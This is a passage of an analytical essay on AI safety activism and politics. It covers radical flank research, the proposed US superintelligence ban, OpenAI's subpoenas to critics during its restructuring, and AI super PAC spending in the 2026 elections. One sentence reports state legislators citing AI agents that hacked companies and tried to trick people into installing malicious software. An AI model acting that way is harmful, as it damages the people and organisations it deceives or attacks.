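Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of both groups, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it was wrong to blame such acts on the existence of groups that campaign for regulation. He warned that ignoring people's concerns can also feed resentment. We can't tell from a single case which of them is right, since millions of people have heard the same warnings and hurt nobody.

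The attack harmed lawful campaigners. Elmore was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and faced questions about the firebombing on landing. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI said some members were anxious about being associated with it, but thought nonviolent organising mattered all the more because it gave people "something other than violence to do".

### Do radicals help or hurt moderates?

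Elmore's experience may be an example of a negative radical flank effect, in which a movement's more extreme groups reduce support for its moderate ones. The effect can also be positive if the extreme groups make the moderates look reasonable.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people, published in 2022. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement, and about a second group in the same movement. The description of the moderate group never changed. When the second group used tactics such as property destruction or violence, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

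Markus Ostarek and colleagues looked for the effect in a real campaign. They surveyed 1,415 people before and after the British group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, London's orbital motorway, over a week in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth.

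Two separate samples of that size could easily differ by 2.6 points through chance. The researchers went back to the same people, which makes a small change easier to detect. But everyone in Britain could hear about the blockade, so there was no one unaffected to compare them with. A United Nations climate conference also opened that week, which might have made people who follow the news closely more aware of both groups. The experiments by Simpson and colleagues avoid this problem, but they measured reactions to a few paragraphs on a screen.

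Other research is less encouraging for radicals. In six earlier experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protests reduced support for the movement that used them. In experiments from 2025, disruptive climate protesters lost support, but people who read about them became more concerned about climate change than people who read about a moderate protest (Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests*, 2025). Real violence seems to do a movement more harm than experiments suggest. The political scientist Omar Wasow estimated that violent protests in the 1960s moved white American voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points.

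Hardly anyone has studied protests about AI. *Go mobilize*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted in 2023 that there was no significant research on whether such protests worked, and looked instead at European protests against genetically modified crops in the late 1990s. Those protests helped bring about a halt of about six years in new approvals. Supermarkets had also dropped modified ingredients, but they could replace them cheaply, whereas an AI developer has no comparable substitute for its main product.

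Applying the climate results to AI is also risky because a radical group can only make moderates look reasonable to people who know it exists. About nine in ten British adults said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, though the surveys probably inflated that figure. Stop AI could barely get reporters to a press conference. The public would also have to tell PauseAI and Stop AI apart, which may be difficult because their names are similar and both came under suspicion after the attack on Altman's home.

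### The bill to ban superintelligence

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress, two weeks after a similar bill in Britain. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms humans at most cognitive tasks, or one that could work out how to destroy humanity or strip it of power and then do so (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It would ban both kinds permanently, with prison terms of up to 20 years.

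It would also stop work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. That compute threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53. Afterwards, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

Some current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind. Scholz, who was not speaking for his employer, thought an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the present course, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Their support is good evidence that their fear is sincere, because the bill would halt much of their employers' most important work. But these public supporters were few compared with the 1,200 who had asked for a way to slow down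 later.

The bill may cover much more than its title suggests. It would forbid any system with a "precursor" trait that could lead to superintelligence, such as the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Del Schlangen points out in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the bill's sponsors describe today's models as able to automate research. By that description, the bill would outlaw products that companies already sell. Criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

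The bill had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress. It was more likely to affect milder measures, such as the audits and incident reports in the FRONTIER Act. A legislator who fears a ban might accept audits as a compromise. Opponents might instead use the ban to portray every AI rule as an attack on the technology.

The order of events so far gives little support to the first possibility. Illinois had already enacted audits, and Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had introduced the FRONTIER Act, before Sanders and Casar published their bill. On 3 September the lawmakers behind three state safety laws called for stronger protection, citing AI agents that had hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software (New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). Six days later, news broke that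 Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic (Huamani's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Legislators therefore had plenty of other reasons to want rules. But PauseAI and others had been demanding a halt since 2023, so an earlier and slower effect remains possible.

The experiments by Simpson and colleagues also give some reason for doubt. Simpson and colleagues found that radical tactics helped the moderates, whereas a Senate bill pursues a radical agenda by conventional means. But their participants were members of the public responding to campaign groups. Members of Congress bargain over the text of bills, where an extreme opening offer may work differently.

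In November, Casar proposed a fallback, a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement. He thought it might win over some Republicans. It would be shorter than the September bill but still strict, since the leading companies are trying to achieve recursive self-improvement.

Researchers could measure the effect on voters fairly easily. They could tell one random group about the proposed ban, a second about a blockade and a third about neither, and ask everyone whether they support yearly safety audits. If about half of people already support audits, each group would need roughly 1,600 people to have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points.

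Congress has too few members for such a test, so the evidence will have to come from what they do and why. If Republicans who rejected the ban sign on to the FRONTIER Act and tell colleagues they did so to prevent something worse, the ban probably helped. If lobbyists persuade members to abandon the FRONTIER Act by linking it to Sanders, the ban did harm. Drafts, private messages and dated lists of cosponsors would be better evidence than either side's later recollections.

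## When the target fights back: subpoenas to critics and election money

OpenAI let the police deal with the protesters who chained its doors. It reacted far more strongly to a few small groups that tried to stop it from changing its legal structure. In 2025 its lawyers sent them subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony. That summer, OpenAI's president and several technology investors backed a new campaign to keep supporters of strict AI regulation out of office.

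### The campaign over OpenAI's structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit whose stated mission was to make sure advanced AI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit company to raise money, but capped investors' returns and left the non-profit's board in control. In December 2024 it proposed turning that company into a public benefit corporation, which must balance a stated public purpose against its shareholders' profits. The non-profit would receive shares and run charitable programmes, but would no longer control the company.

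Critics wanted the non-profit to keep control because its board could, in principle, hold back a dangerous model even if investors lost money. They had no say in the decision, so they appealed to officials who did. State attorneys general supervise charities in the United States, and OpenAI's non-profit was incorporated in Delaware and based in California. The attorney general of either state could have sued to block the plan.

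Several groups challenged the conversion at the same time. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now ran a rival company, had sued to stop it, and Encode filed a brief supporting his request for a court order. In April 2025, former OpenAI employees, academics and others wrote to both attorneys general. The Midas Project, a watchdog whose only employee is its founder, Tyler Johnston, published a 50-page report, *The OpenAI Files*, with the campaign group Tech Oversight. It also organised an open letter asking OpenAI to explain the deal, which gathered more than 10,000 signatures, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025).

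OpenAI gave way on the main point in May 2025, before the open letter appeared, by announcing that the non-profit would keep control. It said it had listened to civic leaders and the two attorneys general. It completed the restructuring on 28 October. Under the final terms, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The foundation's safety committee can stop the company from releasing a model, and on safety questions the directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' profits. OpenAI also promised to warn the attorneys general before making major changes.

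Investors got ordinary shares with no cap on returns, which was what they most wanted. The foundation may have less control in practice than it does formally, because all but one of its board members also sit on the company's board, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports. One critic argued in Lawfare that nobody has ever held a public benefit corporation to account for neglecting its purpose, since only shareholders can sue. But the attorneys general still supervise the foundation, which is a charity. Its first grants totaled $40.5 million for 208 local groups, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). That is about 0.03 percent of its roughly $130 billion stake.

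It is uncertain how much of the concession was due to the critics. Delaware's attorney general was already reviewing the plan by the end of 2024, before most of the letters. Musk's lawsuit also threatened the plan, and in February 2025 he offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI, which made it harder to argue that the non-profit should give up control for a low price. The letters probably gave the attorneys general better arguments and made the first plan more embarrassing to approve. OpenAI's mention of civic leaders is weak evidence of the letters' influence, because a company would rather be seen to listen to the public than to yield to a prosecutor.

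### What the subpoenas demanded

On the evening of 19 August 2025, a man hired by OpenAI's lawyers knocked at Johnston's home in Oklahoma with two 15-page subpoenas, one for the Midas Project and one for Johnston personally. Johnston was away in California. A sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, at home during dinner. By October, at least seven non-profits had disclosed receiving subpoenas: the Midas Project, Encode, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity.

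OpenAI used its defence against Musk's lawsuit as the legal basis. Encode's subpoena contained nine requests, and most of them asked at least partly about Musk or Meta. Three went much further, demanding:

- a list of everyone who had ever funded Encode, with amounts and dates
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or any change to it
- all documents and communications about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI"

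The California legislature was still debating SB 53 at the time. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology reportedly had to answer similar questions about the vetoed SB 1047 and about a bill that might have blocked OpenAI's conversion. According to Futurism, Johnston later said OpenAI wanted to know about every former employee the Midas Project had spoken to and what it had told them.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, publicly defended the subpoenas. He argued that Encode had sided with a competitor in court without fully disclosing its funders, so OpenAI had good reason to ask whether Musk was behind it. He called subpoenas a routine step when an outside group joins a lawsuit, and said a request for "all" documents is standard opening language that lawyers on both sides then narrow. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the company wanted to expose conflicts of interest,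 according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

The suspicion had some basis. Musk was suing OpenAI and trying to buy it, and he had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. But Encode and the Midas Project both denied receiving any funding from him. The Midas Project had taken no part in the lawsuit, and its tax filing showed income of less than $75,000 in the previous year.

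The SB 53 request is the hardest to defend. In *OpenAI #15*, Zvi Mowshowitz went through all nine requests and thought the one about donations from Musk was fair, but found no excuse for demanding everything Encode had on the bill. Kwon replied that OpenAI never opposed SB 53 and had only commented on it. Calvin says that OpenAI asked Newsom to exempt any company that did evaluation work with the federal government, which would have let the leading developers avoid most of the law. The groups had to deal with the requests whatever OpenAI intended, but none of this proves that it meant to frighten anyone, as Calvin believes it did. Lawyers told to look for links to Musk might have drafted the requests too broadly.

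### The cost to a group of three people

A large company can hand a subpoena to its legal department, but Encode had only three full-time staff. Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Lawyers represented Encode for free, which Calvin thought saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. A lawyer charging $500 an hour would have used up more than a quarter of the Midas Project's annual income in one working week.

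The groups also faced problems beyond legal fees. Johnston tried to buy insurance against further legal action, but every insurer refused, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. The Midas Project also had confidential sources, including former OpenAI employees, who might never have spoken to it if they had expected OpenAI to read the notes. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the requests would have a chilling effect and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal costs.

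The groups found lawyers, shared information and objected to the requests. Johnston learned that he did not have to hand over everything. Encode sent a formal objection and says OpenAI never answered it. To avoid distracting from SB 53, Calvin kept most of the details private until Newsom had signed the bill, then published them in October.

Going public took little money and was effective. Kwon responded by posting the full list of requests, which confirmed that the SB 53 demand was real. Several people who had no sympathy for AI safety groups took Calvin's side. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its own mission, wrote that speaking up might risk his whole career, but that "this doesn't seem great". A small group cannot match a company's legal budget, but it can make the company's own staff and customers uncomfortable. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw a drawback in the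 attention, because reporters were now writing about subpoenas when the bigger story was who would control OpenAI.

No court is known to have made the groups hand over the disputed documents. The magistrate judge in the Musk case had already lost patience with OpenAI's requests in general, "having seen the scope of the discovery" it was attempting. On 29 August 2025, the judge blocked further requests about Musk's bid and Meta's part in it for the time being (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). By October the period for gathering evidence had closed, and Kwon said most of OpenAI's questions were still unanswered. Musk's case went to trial in April 2026 with two of its original 26 claims left (Fortune, 2026).

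If OpenAI hoped to silence these critics, it failed. SB 53 became law, and within weeks of its taking effect the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. But subpoenas mainly deter people who have not yet spoken, and nobody can count the groups that decided to criticise a different company or no company at all. Johnston thought the subpoena might have worked on someone a little less experienced. A new group that plans to criticise a large company would be wise to buy insurance and find a lawyer before it publishes.

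### Two networks of election money

The industry's election campaign was far larger and targeted politicians instead of advocates. Leading the Future, the first big super PAC devoted to AI, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together. By April 2026, the group and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

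It wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. Its methods come from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains the strategy, which is to build a huge fund, use it to punish a few opponents, and give money to friendly candidates of both parties.

Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, formed a few months later to counter it. Anthropic has given $40 million to the network's non-profit arm. According to Sledge, Anthropic barred the use of its donations for election work, though a gift that covers a group's other costs can free up money for elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

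Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, mainly attacked candidates they considered too close to the industry. Guardrails Alliance draws on AI workers and teachers' unions and says it wants to "make AI money politically toxic".

The industry had more money, but its opponents spent more on candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from groups that want more regulation, using federal records up to 6 November. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) uses a different tracker and gives a total of $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. Both sources count only spending on federal races, not state races or the super PACs' running costs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through newly created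 Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

### Alex Bores's primary

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target in November 2025. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly and co-author of the RAISE Act, was running for Congress in the state's 12th District, in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the June primary would effectively decide the seat. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* describes a field of nine candidates and Bores's promise to stand up to the AI industry's political influence.

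Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan, or about $13 million, based on Sledge's total of $21.3 million for both networks. Either way, the two networks spent more than $21 million on a single House primary. By Sledge's count, that was more than two-fifths of everything they spent on primaries nationwide.

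Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member. Lasher had been the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, according to Fortune (2026). Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry kept Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, out of Congress but did not get a representative who opposed regulation.

People still disagree about whether the attacks hurt Bores. He told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Supporters point out that he lost by about four points when some had expected ten or fifteen. The attacks made Bores, a state legislator, nationally known, gave him an enemy that many Democratic voters disliked, and brought in more money for him than Leading the Future spent against him.

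But Bores lost. If the gap was four points, the attacks could have decided the race by moving just over two voters in every hundred from him to Lasher. He may also have done better than expected because of Public First's money, while the attacks only hurt him. Nobody can separate the effects of the attacks from those of the money, because Public First would probably not have spent so much if Leading the Future had left Bores alone. The race does show that an industry attack can lead another group to spend money defending its target. A less prominent legislator could not count on that help in a year when several others were under attack.

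After June both networks became more cautious. By late October only 5 percent of their spending on candidates had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge suggests that the New York race made the industry retreat from public view, as anger over data centres and jobs grew. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The November results

Hashim (2026) wrote *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* for Transformer the morning after the Democrats' sweeping victory on 3 November. He thought AI had not decided most people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. But he also thought industry super PACs had failed while safety super PACs "won big", and he expected members of Congress to fear the industry's money less. He predicted that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act would pass early in 2027.

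The results by candidate are more mixed. The table shows the general-election races that Gage lists, leaving out Leading the Future's other wins, which came in safe seats.

| Network | Its side won | Its side lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Moskowitz (D), Florida | Graham (R), South Carolina Senate; Flint (R), Montana; Buckhout (R), North Carolina |
| Public First, for Democrats | Rutinel, Colorado; Poindexter, Ohio; Brooks, Pennsylvania; Wiener, California | None |
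| Public First, for Republicans | Ricketts, Nebraska Senate | De La Cruz, Texas; Mealer, Texas; Marques, Alabama; Singer, Florida |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, against candidates | Ten targets, nine of them Republicans | None |

Of the 13 candidates the two main networks backed, all five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost. Party explains the results much better than the source of the money does. In Florida's 25th District, where the networks backed opposing candidates, Leading the Future's Democrat beat Public First's Republican. If Public First had backed only Democrats, it would have a perfect record without having changed any result.

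Hashim counts South Carolina as the only competitive race that Leading the Future entered, while Gage counts three, presumably because they disagree about which seats were in doubt. South Carolina was Leading the Future's most expensive loss in November. Two super PACs linked to the group spent $4.8 million there on Darline Graham, whose opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline".

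All ten candidates that the two attack groups targeted lost. Gage reports the record as 11 out of 11, but that counts Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups targeted him. Nine of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so the national swing may explain their defeats. It cannot explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in Los Angeles, but a single race is weak evidence, and he could have lost for many other reasons.

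Scott Wiener won in San Francisco after writing two AI safety bills, which shows that writing such bills need not end a political career. His win is weak evidence that voters reward AI safety laws, because the seat was safe for Democrats.

### Picking winners

Super PACs can make themselves look powerful by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. Leading the Future's Republican arm spent $747,550 on one Texas candidate and $511,025 on another. Both won their March primaries with more than half the vote, which in Texas avoids a run-off. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* points out that their races were therefore never close.

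Fairshake claimed to have backed winners in about 92 percent of its races in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, sorted those races by how close they were expected to be and found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 in which they were favoured, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. In Ohio, cryptocurrency groups spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but he won. Fairshake had taken credit for Brown's defeat two years earlier, when Republicans did well across the country.

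Losses in close races can mislead too. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called in November. But they had mostly backed Republicans in those races, and Republicans lost nearly everywhere. A fair test would compare each candidate they backed with similar candidates of the same party who got no such help.

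AI money may also have become a liability for candidates. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found 136 races for federal office or state governor in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account. One attacked Laurie Buckhout for accepting an AI super PAC's support. Tech Oversight argues that campaigns test their messages carefully, so more than a hundred of them would not have chosen this one unless it worked. The count is useful evidence of what campaigns believed would work, but it comes from a group that wants politicians to keep saying such things. The advertisements were mostly about data centres, living costs and corruption, with very little about extinction.

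Voters gave conflicting signs. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also thinks opposition to data centres helped decide key races. But the exit poll asked about AI and data centres by name, which tends to raise the figure. The ballot measures are better evidence because each put a single question to voters, but those questions were about what to build nearby, not about safety rules.

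### What campaign spending can do

The candidate who spends more wins around nine in ten House races. This is weak evidence of money's effect, because donors prefer likely winners and popular candidates find it easier to raise money. The economist Steven Levitt partly addressed this problem in 1994 by studying House races in which the same two candidates met more than once, since their personal qualities stayed much the same while their spending changed. He found that an extra $100,000, worth about $250,000 today, moved the result by at most a third of a percentage point.

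Experiments on campaigning also find small or brief effects. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on leaflets, calls, visits and other contact with voters in general elections. Their best estimate of the average effect on whom people voted for was zero. In 2006 Alan Gerber and colleagues randomized where and when a Texas governor's campaign advertised on television. The heaviest advertising raised the governor's support by around five points, but most of the gain was gone within a week.

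Despite these findings, the money can still do harm. Kalla and Broockman found larger effects in primaries, where voters cannot rely on party labels and often know little about the candidates. Leading the Future's $8.1 million was therefore more likely to matter against Bores in June than a similar sum would have been in November. Small effects can also decide close races. If both sides spend heavily, their efforts may cancel out, but either side would lose ground if it stopped alone.

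### Fear of spending

A super PAC can influence laws without changing any election. Suppose a committee favours an audit rule by 11 votes to 9, and two supporters switch because they fear an $8 million attack. The rule fails, and no election record shows why. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency super PACs' leverage in Congress comes from such fear. Unspent money can have the same effect as spent money, and Leading the Future still had $31 million in reserve in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

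Its first target, Bores, fits this explanation because he was running in a seat that any Democrat would win. Attacking him could not change the balance of power in Congress, but it did warn every other state legislator what might happen to them if they wrote an AI safety law. The warning seems to have had limited effect. Illinois adopted mandatory audits within weeks of Bores's defeat, and in September the lawmakers behind all three state safety laws, including Bores, jointly asked for stronger ones. But these lawmakers had already committed themselves, and there would be no record of a legislator who quietly decided not to sponsor a bill.

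Election losses should weaken the threat, as Hashim expects, but they may not end it. A member of Congress with a safe seat has more to fear from a primary than from a national swing, and the industry's one notable success was in a primary. Leading the Future says that "2028 will show who actually cares", and it finished the year with more than $20 million.

Public First now offers legislators some protection, and may pose a threat of its own, but that protection depends heavily on money from one AI company. White told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the fight between the networks mirrors the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. Opponents can use this to dismiss safety rules as one company's attempt to hold back another. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have overridden state laws. If the company pushes for a federal law that does the same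 in the new Congress, Public First may have to choose between its largest known donor and the state laws whose authors it spent millions to defend.
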